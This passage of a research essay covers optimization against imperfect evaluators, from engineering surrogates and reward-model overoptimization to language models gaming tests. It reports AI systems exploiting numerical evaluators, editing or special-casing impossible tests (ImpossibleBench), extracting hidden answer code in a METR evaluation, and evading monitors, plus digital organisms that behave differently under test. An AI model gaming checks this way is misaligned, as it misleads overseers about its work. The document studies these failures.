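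*Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization* (Yao, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) uses a penalty instead. The method trains a critic network to distinguish proposed designs from those in the dataset, and lowers the score of any proposal that looks less typical than the average existing design. A penalty weight of zero lets the search optimize the surrogate freely, while a very large weight makes it only imitate the data. The method adjusts this weight during the search. Across the paper's benchmark tasks, it achieved an average rank of 3.8 for the best single design, against 5.5 for the next method.

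Yao, Gee and Bastani (2025) observe in *Diversity By Design* that ordinary optimization algorithms, including evolutionary ones, can often exploit a surrogate's overestimates of unfamiliar designs. They add a KL penalty, the same kind of term developers use to train language models, to keep the whole batch of proposals about as varied as the data.

Another approach leaves the search free and makes the surrogate pessimistic. Dao and colleagues describe a method that trains the surrogate to predict low scores for the designs that a climb reaches early on. Errors outside the data remain large, but they lower scores, so they don't steer the search there. Dao and colleagues add that such corrections help little if they make the surrogate reliable only where the search rarely goes.

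All these methods can miss designs unlike the existing ones, which are often what people are searching for. In the invented example, a search confined to the data stops at a quality of 8 and misses the 9 just outside. Yang and colleagues prove that the error of the design they find is at most the error of the best possible design plus two terms. The first is twice the surrogate's largest error on realistic designs, the same doubling as in the bound for errors of at most δ. The second grows with the distance between the best possible design and the closest one that the generator can produce. If the best design is very unusual, this second term is large and the bound is weak.

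Their flow experiment does not reveal this drawback, because the 100 target maps came from the same kind of ground as the training examples. A realistic answer always existed, so a method lost nothing by searching only among realistic answers. A harder test would require performance that nothing in the data achieves.

Staying near the data doesn't always make designs much worse, however. Yang and colleagues also designed masks for printing circuits on silicon, using a surrogate and a generator trained on masks from a numerical optimizer. On simulated wafers, their masks averaged 0.01 places where an edge was too far from its intended position, compared with 0.21 for a leading numerical optimizer. Designs that stay near the data can still combine good features of existing designs in new ways.

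The penalty is also unnecessary when new measurements are possible. Kim and colleagues contrast offline search with online search, in which engineers deliberately test uncertain designs and add the results to the data. Offline search tends to avoid the untested region because it has only one chance.

### Errors inside the tested region

A search can go wrong even where the evaluator has proved accurate, contrary to what Premise 3 suggests, because accuracy checks usually report an average. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that a surrogate can rank the worst candidate first even when its R², the share of variation in true quality that its predictions explain, is as close to 1 as one likes. Suppose 10,000 designs have true qualities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the surrogate predicts all of them exactly except the worst, which it scores at 1.01. Its R²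 is 0.999, but a search that picks the top score picks the worst design.

All of those designs are familiar, and a random check of 100 of them would find no error 99% of the time. Ma and Zhao show more generally that if a fraction p of candidates is badly overrated, the chance of picking one from a pool of N can grow in proportion to N × p until it is close to 1. An error affecting one design in 1,000 could determine which design wins in about a tenth of searches over 100 designs and in most searches over several thousand.

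They also compared R² with actual results on design tasks for which they knew the true quality of every candidate, including 15,625 neural network architectures. In the weakest of six experimental conditions, the rank correlation between R² and the quality lost by trusting the surrogate was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.54. The correlation was stronger in the other five, but a team running a real search could not tell which condition it was in.

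Deliberate attacks find such errors too. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier system that generated realistic chip layouts designed to make a surrogate of the manufacturing process fail. This weakens the case for their own remedy, since a generator of realistic designs can evidently produce ones that the surrogate gets wrong. But that system was searching for errors, and a search for good designs may encounter them far less often.

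*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews theoretical results that make it harder to say where the tested region ends. One concerns choosing a fixed number of sets that together cover as many items as possible, such as sites for ten clinics that will reach the most households. Someone who can check the coverage of any choice of sites can get at least 63% of the best possible coverage by adding the most useful site each time. A model can also learn, from a reasonable number of examples, to predict the coverage of almost every choice very accurately. Yet no method can use such examples alone to reliably find a choice with even a fixed fraction of the best coverage, whichever distribution the examples come from.

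This happens because the features that determine the best choice hardly affect typical ones, so the examples do not reveal them. The good choices may lie within the range of the data but be so rare that errors on them barely affect the average. These are worst-case results about specially constructed problems. They show that average accuracy does not guarantee a good choice, but not that ordinary design problems behave this way.

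Qian and colleagues also prove that, for several standard kinds of search, an evaluator only has to be accurate on the designs the search examines along its path. That path is hard to predict in practice, and their method constructs likely paths from the old data. Neither half of premise 3 is therefore sufficient alone, because large errors in a distant region are harmless if the path avoids it, and leaving the data is harmless if the evaluator is accurate along the path.

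### Unfamiliar designs that were real improvements

Engineers can't simply discard every unfamiliar design with a high score, because some are not errors. NASA's oddly branched satellite antenna worked when built, and Linden's evolved Yagi beat a conventional one.

These successes came from solvers, whose equations still apply to arrangements that nobody has tried, so they are weaker evidence about learned surrogates. In topology optimization, a real improvement and an error can look alike, because a fine perforation that improves a beam and a checkerboard that ruins it are both patterns of small holes. The appearance of the part misled engineers at first, and they told the two apart by analysing the computation.

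Claims of success from learned models need the same scrutiny. Ma and Zhao describe a campaign in which a model screened millions of possible crystals for stability, and an autonomous laboratory, guided by the rankings, reported making dozens of new compounds within weeks. Independent researchers re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of the claimed successes were misidentified or already known. The already known compounds show that a search can appear to have left the tested region when it has not. The misidentified ones suggest a fault in the laboratory's analysis of what it had made, so they are not evidence that the model's stability rankings were wrong.

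## Optimizing against learned reward models

A reward model is a surrogate fitted to people's choices, so search against it could fail in the same way as search against the learned flow solver. Researchers can study this failure more closely in language models than in engineering because generating another answer takes very little compute. They can measure true quality at many points along a search, while an engineer has to build an object for each point. Gao and colleagues made the founding measurement in 2022, and most later work extends or qualifies some part of it.

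### From pairwise choices to a score

Developers start with a language model already trained on examples of good answers. In *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a test bench for these methods, that model wrote two answers to each of 10,000 instructions, and crowdworkers picked the better one. The researchers then trained a copy of the model to output one number per answer.

If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). Scores of 2 and 1 therefore give a probability of 73%. The training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. In this example, it is 0.31 if the person picked the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if not. A model that has learned nothing gives each answer in a pair a probability of 50%, so its penalty is 0.69.

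Only differences between the reward model's scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Both answers in every pair came from the starting model, so the reward model was tested only on the kinds of answers the starting model tends to write.

### Best-of-n as a single generation

Best-of-n sampling amounts to one generation of evolution. The starting model produces the population, the reward model scores it, and the search stops without generating new candidates from the highest-scoring ones. If Linden had built the best of his 360,000 random wire shapes, he would have been doing best-of-n.

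Other methods add inheritance. In expert iteration, developers train the model on its own best-of-n winners. In reinforcement learning, they adjust it after every batch of scored answers, so each step starts where the last one ended. Dubois and colleagues asked people to compare each method's answers with those of OpenAI's Davinci003 model. The starting model won 44% of comparisons, expert iteration 46%, best-of-1,024 51%, and reinforcement learning 55%. Expert iteration did worse than the sampling it learned from, so inheritance alone evidently doesn't guarantee a better result.

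Researchers usually measure the strength of the search by KL divergence. For best-of-n, there is a simple formula. Rank all the answers that the starting model could give by score, and let u be the fraction that score lower than a particular answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the winners, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). That average is −1/n, so

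KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

All logarithms here are natural. For n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.91, and for n = 60,000 it gives 10.00.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives only an upper limit. A model with two equally likely answers can never move further than log 2, or 0.69, even though the formula's value keeps growing with the number of samples. The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to come up twice, which is a reasonable assumption for paragraphs but not for 60,000 attempts at a one-word reply.

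### The founding measurement

Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers held back 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

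Gold scores rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and with the starting model's average score set to zero, two formulas fitted the curves:

- Best-of-n: true reward = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: true reward = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and its height is b times that distance. Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the peak distance, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times.

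The table uses invented coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0.25, to show how slowly best-of-n gets there.

| Samples n | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to 60,000 and found that the formula predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, though the extrapolation was modest, because 60 times as many samples increase d by only 30%. The reinforcement learning formula was not tested this way, and it cannot be right near d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep gain. An alternative formula without that flaw extrapolated worse.

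They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which rose faster than their fits predicted. In practice, however, a developer has only the proxy score, not the true one.

The curve is smooth only when averaged over many questions. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table gives the winning answers for a proxy with 12 million parameters.

| Samples n | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
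|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A hole drilled in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The search found the right answer within ten samples and then discarded it. The gold model also scored the pothole slightly higher than the sponge, so it is an imperfect measure too.

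### What moves the peak

With 90,000 training comparisons and a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed nearly constant and b shrank as the proxy grew. A larger proxy reward model therefore allowed more search before the decline and gave a higher peak.

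More data also helped, but the trend was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. One group trained on 2,000 comparisons had a test loss of 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 expected from random guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times lowered the loss only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

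Gao and colleagues optimized language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that size had little effect on overoptimization. The larger model started out better and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers had expected the larger model to overoptimize sooner.

Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and other evidence is mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a finding that a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion-parameter model under direct alignment, which trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It also cites experiments in which more capable agents often exploited misspecified rewards more, earning higher proxy scores and lower true ones. However, those experiments concern misspecified objectives rather than errors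 in a learned evaluator.

In these experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its only effect on the gold score was to halt the model earlier on the same curve, which a developer could also do by stopping training sooner. Because the penalty only widened the gap between the two scores, Gao and colleagues set it to zero in all their other experiments, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. Kwa's theorem about heavy-tailed rewards is a separate reason to doubt the penalty.

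KL divergence also works poorly for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve and to overoptimize. When the results were plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL divergence without adding optimization.

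Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons should move the peak too. Suppose developers split a distance d into k rounds, collect new labels for each, and find the same a and b every time. Gao and colleagues show that the final reward is then d(a − b·log d + b·log k). Retraining therefore adds b·d·log k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments with this pattern, in which retraining slowed overoptimization but each further round helped less. The formula can't hold for unlimited k, because the reward would then grow without limit.

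### What the two coefficients measure

Gao and colleagues interpret a and b using two types of Goodhart's law. The proxy score rises roughly linearly with d. They attribute the gap between its slope and a to ordinary noise (the regressional type), and most of b to answers outside the training data (the extremal type).

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, October 2026) studies a gentle kind of optimization that weights each item by exp(t × score) and slowly raises t. The paper proves that the gain in true quality begins as A·√KL + B·KL, which is a·d − b·d² in the notation used above, with a = A and b = −B. Gao's group had found the same form by experiment for best-of-n. The proven result holds for almost any proxy as long as the optimization is slight.

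Their formula for A supports this reading of a. When the proxy is true quality plus independent noise, the slope of true quality divided by the slope of the proxy score equals true quality's share of the variance in scores, which is 0.8 in Example A. If quality and noise are also normally distributed, B is exactly zero, so the noise lowers the slope of true quality but the curve stays straight.

The interpretation of B is less certain, because the curve can bend even when no new items are introduced. Choi's group reweighted a fixed set of summaries, translations and stories that people had already rated, yet including B reduced the prediction error by 6% to 34% compared with using A alone. A negative B this early indicates that gains are levelling off, and Choi's group explicitly do not treat it as a forecast of decline. The declines in Gao's data come much later, at KL divergences of several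 units, while this method covers only values up to 0.10.

In best-of-n sampling, every candidate comes from the model that wrote the training pairs, so even the selected answer falls within the training distribution. But the best of 60,000 answers is extremely rare for that model, and the reward model has probably seen few like it. The failure therefore occurs in a thinly covered part of the tested region, much like the rare errors hidden by an average accuracy score.

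### The laws revisited with newer models

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale to determine how the amount of training data affects the peak in true reward. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model, generated the answers. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest true reward at each data size.

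The measured peaks closely followed the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons, as the theoretical bound suggests. For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line. On the fitted curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons occurs by about 10,000.

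The result fills a gap Gao's group left, but it singles out the predicted formula less clearly than those figures suggest. A plain logarithm explained a statistically indistinguishable 99.0% for the same proxy and did slightly better when the labels were noisy. The tests consistently favoured the square root of the logarithm only for the larger proxies with noise-free labels.

Proxies trained on more data also had more prompts and more training steps. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons and each step used 600, so the smallest proxy was trained on two prompts for one step, and the largest on 1,000 prompts for 500 steps. The benefit of more data may come partly from the variety of prompts. The extra training steps are a less likely explanation if Gao's result on repeated data also holds here.

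The theory implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies an increase of at most 2.3 nats. In best-of-n, this means at most ten times as many samples. Aouad and colleagues found similar fits when simulated rater noise flipped about a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-n with the exponential reweighting that Choi's group used. They did not train a language model against their proxies or use human preferences, and they name both as open tests.

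Their peaks alone do not show how steep the decline is afterwards. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports an analysis in which Khalaf and colleagues identify four curve shapes under different conditions: steady improvement, a rise and fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. An imperfect proxy therefore does not necessarily produce the curve that Gao's group measured.

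### Whether people see the fall

Gao's group used a gold model throughout, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already reported a fall in human judgements. Its researchers optimized models to different degrees against one reward model and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

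Dubois and colleagues found the same rise and fall in 2023 with general instructions, a 7-billion-parameter starting model and paid crowdworkers. It occurred with reinforcement learning, best-of-n and expert iteration. The fall also appeared when language models with deliberately varied and noisy judgements replaced the crowdworkers, but not when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied all the labels.

Dubois's group suspects that disagreement among raters partly caused the fall in performance, because noisy labels make a worse reward model. Human raters differed from the majority view at a rate of 0.35, compared with 0.10 for the GPT-4 prompt. Noise can't be the whole explanation, though, since Gao's gold model gave perfectly consistent labels and performance still fell. With a cleaner reward model, performance may peak later, beyond the range they tested.

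The answers also grew longer, from an average of 278 characters to 570 with best-of-16, and the crowdworkers tended to prefer longer answers. Some of the measured improvement may therefore reflect this preference. That would be an incomplete specification, which comparing against human raters cannot reveal.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as general experience that training reward climbs while downstream quality peaks and then declines. There is less human data on recent models than this suggests. Choi's group used real human ratings and could predict the early gains, but only at KL divergences below that of best-of-2 sampling, about 0.19. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the gain, measured with a second reward model, was about half of what ideal reweighting would have given at the same KL divergence. Recent human ratings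 therefore support the early rise, but the human evidence for the decline dates from 2020 and 2023 and comes from models far weaker than today's.

### The curve in engineering

Engineers have measured a fall of this kind at least once, in robots. In *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software*, Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016) evolved controllers for 20 small wheeled robots that had to gather on one of two black circles. The score was the share of robots on the fuller circle after four minutes. Each controller was a neural network with 50 adjustable weights. In every iteration, the algorithm tested 100 networks ten times each in simulation, kept the best 20, and filled the other 80 places with mutated copies of them.

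The researchers ran this search 30 times and saved the best network after 4, 16, 64 and 256 iterations. They then tested each saved network once more in simulation and once on the real robots. Between iterations 64 and 256, performance improved in simulation and got worse in reality, and both changes were statistically significant. The networks had become better at the simulated task, since lucky scores during the search can't explain an improvement that showed up in a fresh run.

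Birattari and colleagues call this overdesign and compare it to overfitting in machine learning. They describe their evidence as preliminary because it covers one design method and one task. In a thesis on the same problem, Ligot used one simulator for design and a different one to stand in for reality. His experiments also support treating the reality gap as a failure to generalize.

The table sets the parts of the reward-model curve beside the engineering evidence.

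| Part of the curve | Reward models | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| The score outruns true quality | Measured repeatedly | Measured in robots and in the flow surrogate |
| True quality falls with more search | Measured with gold models and people | Measured in one robot experiment |
| A formula predicts the decline | Gao and colleagues, tested in advance for best-of-n | Assumed |
| A better evaluator delays the decline | Measured for model size and data | Assumed, though better finite elements reduce checkerboards |

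Four checkpoints are too few to fit a curve, so the robot results don't show whether true performance follows either of Gao's formulas. The antenna results are even less informative, because neither Linden nor the NASA group built antennas from successive stages of one search. Their successes leave open whether performance would have declined later in the search.

The engineering evidence also conflicts with Gao's finding that a larger language model exploited the reward model no more than a smaller one. According to Birattari and colleagues, simpler controllers in earlier robot experiments scored lower than flexible neural networks in simulation but higher in reality. The robot controllers were evolved from scratch inside the simulator, whereas both language models had first learned from human-written answers, which may have kept their output closer to what the reward model could judge.

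## Automated judges, test suites and optimizers that can model them

The language models in the last section were trained against a reward model that returned only a number. Many other evaluators are ordinary programs, or language models with written grading instructions, and a capable model can often read them or guess what they check. The evolved antennas could not do this with their solvers. The closest modern equivalent of the antenna searches is evolution in which a language model writes the new candidates, as in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve.

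### Evolution with a language model writing the changes

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. Most require finding an object with an extreme property, such as the tightest packing of eleven cubes in a larger one. The user normally supplies the evaluator that scores AlphaEvolve's programs.

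In the mode the researchers used most, each program is a search method. It gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, and it receives that object's score. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates. This is efficient, but it puts the evaluator under much more selection pressure than one would expect from the number of model calls.

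The researchers report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Two common flaws they name are evaluators that checked a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere, and evaluators that relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models.

The first problem the researchers tried asks for a function that overlaps strongly with a shifted copy of itself, relative to the square of its total area, for every shift between 0 and 1. Mathematicians had proved that the best possible ratio lies between 0.37 and 0.411. The researchers let the language model propose any function and estimated the areas numerically. Every time, the system eventually produced a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the numerical integration and got an impossibly high score.

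Suppose, for example, that a program estimates the area under a curve from its height at 1,000 evenly spaced points. A curve with extremely thin spikes at those points and zero elsewhere has almost no area under it, but the program samples only the tops of the spikes and returns a large area. If the errors in the numerator and denominator differ, a ratio of two such estimates can take almost any value.

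Georgiev and colleagues would now restrict the search to bounded step functions with steps of fixed width, whose areas a program can compute exactly. They did not rerun this problem, but AlphaEvolve had improved the published bounds on several related problems under the same restriction.

The winning function's irregular shape alone was not a sign of error. On one of the related problems, the record-setting step functions also looked highly irregular, and another mathematician who later tried various optimization methods could not improve on them.

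### A better score than the true answer allows

A second false score came from joining correct points with straight lines. In a network, the edge density is the share of possible pairs that have a link, and the triangle density is the share of possible triples in which all three pairs do. Mathematicians know the lowest possible triangle density for every edge density, and it follows a curve made of arches. The researchers tested whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover that curve by having each program supply 100 networks. They plotted the two densities of each network as a point, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and gave higher scores for smaller areas under the lines. The winning area was smaller than the area under the true curve, because a straight line between two points on an arch passes below it.

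Under the known formula, a network with an edge density of 1/2 can avoid triangles, while one with an edge density of 2/3 must have a triangle density of at least 0.222. Halfway between these edge densities, a straight line joining the two points gives 0.111, but the true minimum is 0.119. The true curve is made of arches that bulge above the straight lines between their ends, so a program scored higher by placing points where the lines cut off as much of the arches as possible.

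The repair used a proof that when edge density rises, the minimum triangle density cannot fall and can rise by at most three times as much. Between points, the new score assumed the worst that this inequality allows. With points only at 1/2 and 2/3, it assigns a triangle density of 0.222 halfway between them, so a program that leaves gaps gets a worse score than it deserves. The search then converged on the correct curve. After the repair, the evaluator's errors could only lower scores, which is one of the conditions that protect a search from selecting candidates that score better than they should.

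The researchers took other precautions before any exploit appeared. For problems sensitive to rounding, they compared a fast evaluator that rounds its numbers with a slower one that uses exact fractions. When they looked for seven equal cylinders that all touch each other, they required every contact to fall inside a cube 100 units wide, because the search could otherwise use nearly parallel cylinders to exploit rounding errors.

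These repairs support the view that developers can fix exploits as they find them. But these exploits were unusually easy to spot, because mathematics ruled out a ratio above 0.411 or an area below the known minimum. A false improvement of 1% on a problem with no known limit would be harder to notice. The paper also doesn't report how often exploits occurred across the 67 problems.

An unexpected result can also expose a mistake by the people who designed the search. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, the researchers thought they knew the exact boundary between possible and impossible cases, but the search could not rule out a thin strip they had considered impossible. They had wrongly excluded the strip because they overlooked the consequences of requiring the roots to sum to zero. Another mathematician has since proved the revised inequalities they proposed.

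A score can also mislead without any solver error if it specifies the problem incompletely. On a problem about sums and products of numbers, AlphaEvolve found sets that beat the known rate of growth at the sizes tested. The researchers concluded that the advantage would disappear for very large sets, which the problem was about.

### Recognising the scoring function

The same experiments suggest that a language model can infer what its evaluator measures. In one, Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve only that the hidden scoring function had something to do with number theory. AlphaEvolve settled on constructions built from the Möbius function, a standard tool for studying prime numbers and the right one for this problem. It did not solve the problem, as its best score was 0.938 against a known bound of about 0.993.

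On several classical inequalities with known answers, the system proposed the right kind of function within one or two rounds. The researchers attribute this to its ability to "recover or recognize the scoring function". They note that a conventional optimizer would have gradually approached a bell curve as a list of numbers, without identifying the curve.

Recognising the target helped here because it was the real one. The same ability could help a model find where an evaluator is wrong. In the integration case, the impossible scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the language model reasoned about how the program estimated areas, or wrote many odd functions and selection kept the ones that happened to score well.

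An optimizer that can model its evaluator may need much less search to find an exploit. If each candidate in a blind search has a 0.001 probability of exploiting the evaluator, the search needs about 700 candidates for an even chance of finding one exploit. A model that recognises the flaw might produce one on its first attempt. Training a model that exploits with probability p to do so every time also requires a KL divergence of log(1/p), which is 6.9 when p is 0.001 but only 0.7 when p is 0.5. A limit on the number of samples, or on the distance from the starting model, therefore gives little protection once the starting model can find the exploit by itself.

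### Tests that no correct program can pass

Evolved programs exploited flaws in their tests before language models could write code. GenProg, for example, "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often language models do something similar. Its tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to large existing projects. A language model altered the tests so that they contradicted the written specification.

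The "one-off" version changes one expected answer. For example, if a function should find two numbers with a certain property between 10 and 20, the altered test requires three. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test alongside the altered one, so the same input requires two different outputs. The researchers instructed models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong. A program that follows the specification fails, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating.

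They checked this logic by running the known correct repairs, and empty ones, against the altered SWE-bench tests. They removed the tasks where either repair passed, which were 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not run the same check on LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions.

The table gives results for GPT-5, the strongest model they tested.

| Tasks | Condition | Cheating rate |
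|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | Strict instructions | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict instructions | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Looser instructions | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict, with an option to flag the task and stop | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | Strict instructions | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Strict instructions | 1% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Loose instructions | 92% |

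The one-off rate on SWE-bench is probably higher because those exploits are easier to write. Code can pass the one-off version by treating one input as a special case, whereas passing the conflicting version requires code that returns different results for the same input, or a change to the tests.

More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in over 79% of their classified cases, while GPT-5 and o3 used four different methods, each in more than 14% of cases.

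Zhong and colleagues also varied the models' access to the evaluator. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to near zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped models from editing them, but models could still write code to suit particular tests. Letting models resubmit after a failure raised both the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks, from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones, from 33% to 38%.

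These rates come from 2025 models on tasks they had no honest way to pass, so they don't measure how often models cheat on ordinary tasks. The finding most relevant to the engineering precedent is that one model's rate ranged from 1% to 92% on the same tasks, depending on the wording of its instructions. The search that produces wire shapes in a solver has no comparable sensitivity, because it takes no instructions.

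### One model with three time horizons

When a model often games its tests, evaluators have to decide how to count the gamed results. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it set out to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests.

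| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The choice of rule changes the estimate by a factor of at least 24, while the whole interval under the standard method spans a factor of 8. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a long horizon, so it isn't a neutral compromise. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

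Counting cheating as failure gives a safe minimum only if METR detected all the cheating, because any undetected case still counts as a success. This method may also understate what the model can do, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It based its judgment that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

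OpenAI's legal and communications staff reviewed and approved the post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions in response, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Automated judges

A test suite checks only what somebody wrote down as code. An automated judge can grade an essay or a conversation, but it makes grading errors. Researchers commonly check whether it favors the answer it reads first, longer answers, or answers written by its own model. These errors don't affect a search equally.

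If a team shows each pair of answers in both orders, or in random order, the judge's position bias gives no answer a consistent advantage. Length is a property of the answer itself, so repeated selection can increase it. Best-of-n sampling can only pick the longest answers the model already writes, while training can push the model towards answers longer than any it wrote before. A judge's preference for its own style has little effect when all the candidates come from the same model, because they share the advantage. It matters when the candidates come from different models, or when training can make a model's answers more like the judge's.

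In the programming experiments, every pass on an impossible task is a known case of cheating, so these passes can be used to measure how often a judge misses cheating. Zhong and colleagues used language models as monitors to spot these cases. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of them on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where the code is longer and more complicated.

A monitor's misses matter more when the optimizer can try again. If a monitor misses 12% of cheating attempts and the misses are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one of five attempts gets through. If it misses half, the chance is 97%. Misses are probably not independent, since one model's attempts resemble one another. Repeated attempts may therefore help the optimizer less than this, but a type of exploit that the monitor overlooks may get through every time.

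Checks against human judgments would reveal a judge's shared blind spots. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, a team relying only on the single GPT-4 prompt would have seen no decline and had no reason to stop. The team could not have told from the judge's scores whether the decline was absent or lay beyond the range tested.

A candidate can also interfere with its judge, much as one GenProg program deleted the files containing the correct answers. A language model acting as judge reads both its grading instructions and the candidate's answer as text, so the answer's wording can influence how the judge applies the instructions.

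### Organisms that stopped replicating during a test

The candidates discussed so far behaved the same whether or not anyone was measuring them. Lehman and colleagues describe an exception in Charles Ofria's experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so replicated faster. To study how organisms cope with harmful mutations, Ofria needed to stop them from evolving faster replication.

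1. The system paused whenever a mutation occurred and put the mutant in a separate test environment.
2. It measured how fast the mutant replicated there.
3. It eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent, and otherwise returned it to the population.

Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population.

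He changed the test inputs to match the random ones in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept improving because organisms now performed the helpful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and those that passed could use the task afterwards. He fixed the problem by tracking replication rates along each family line and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

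Some random mutations happened to link a particular input to halting, and the test eliminated fast mutants without that link. The organisms did not understand that they were in a test. Three conditions were enough: the test differed detectably from normal life, behaviour could depend on the difference, and selection favoured organisms whose behaviour did. A wire antenna does not meet the second condition because its shape is fixed.

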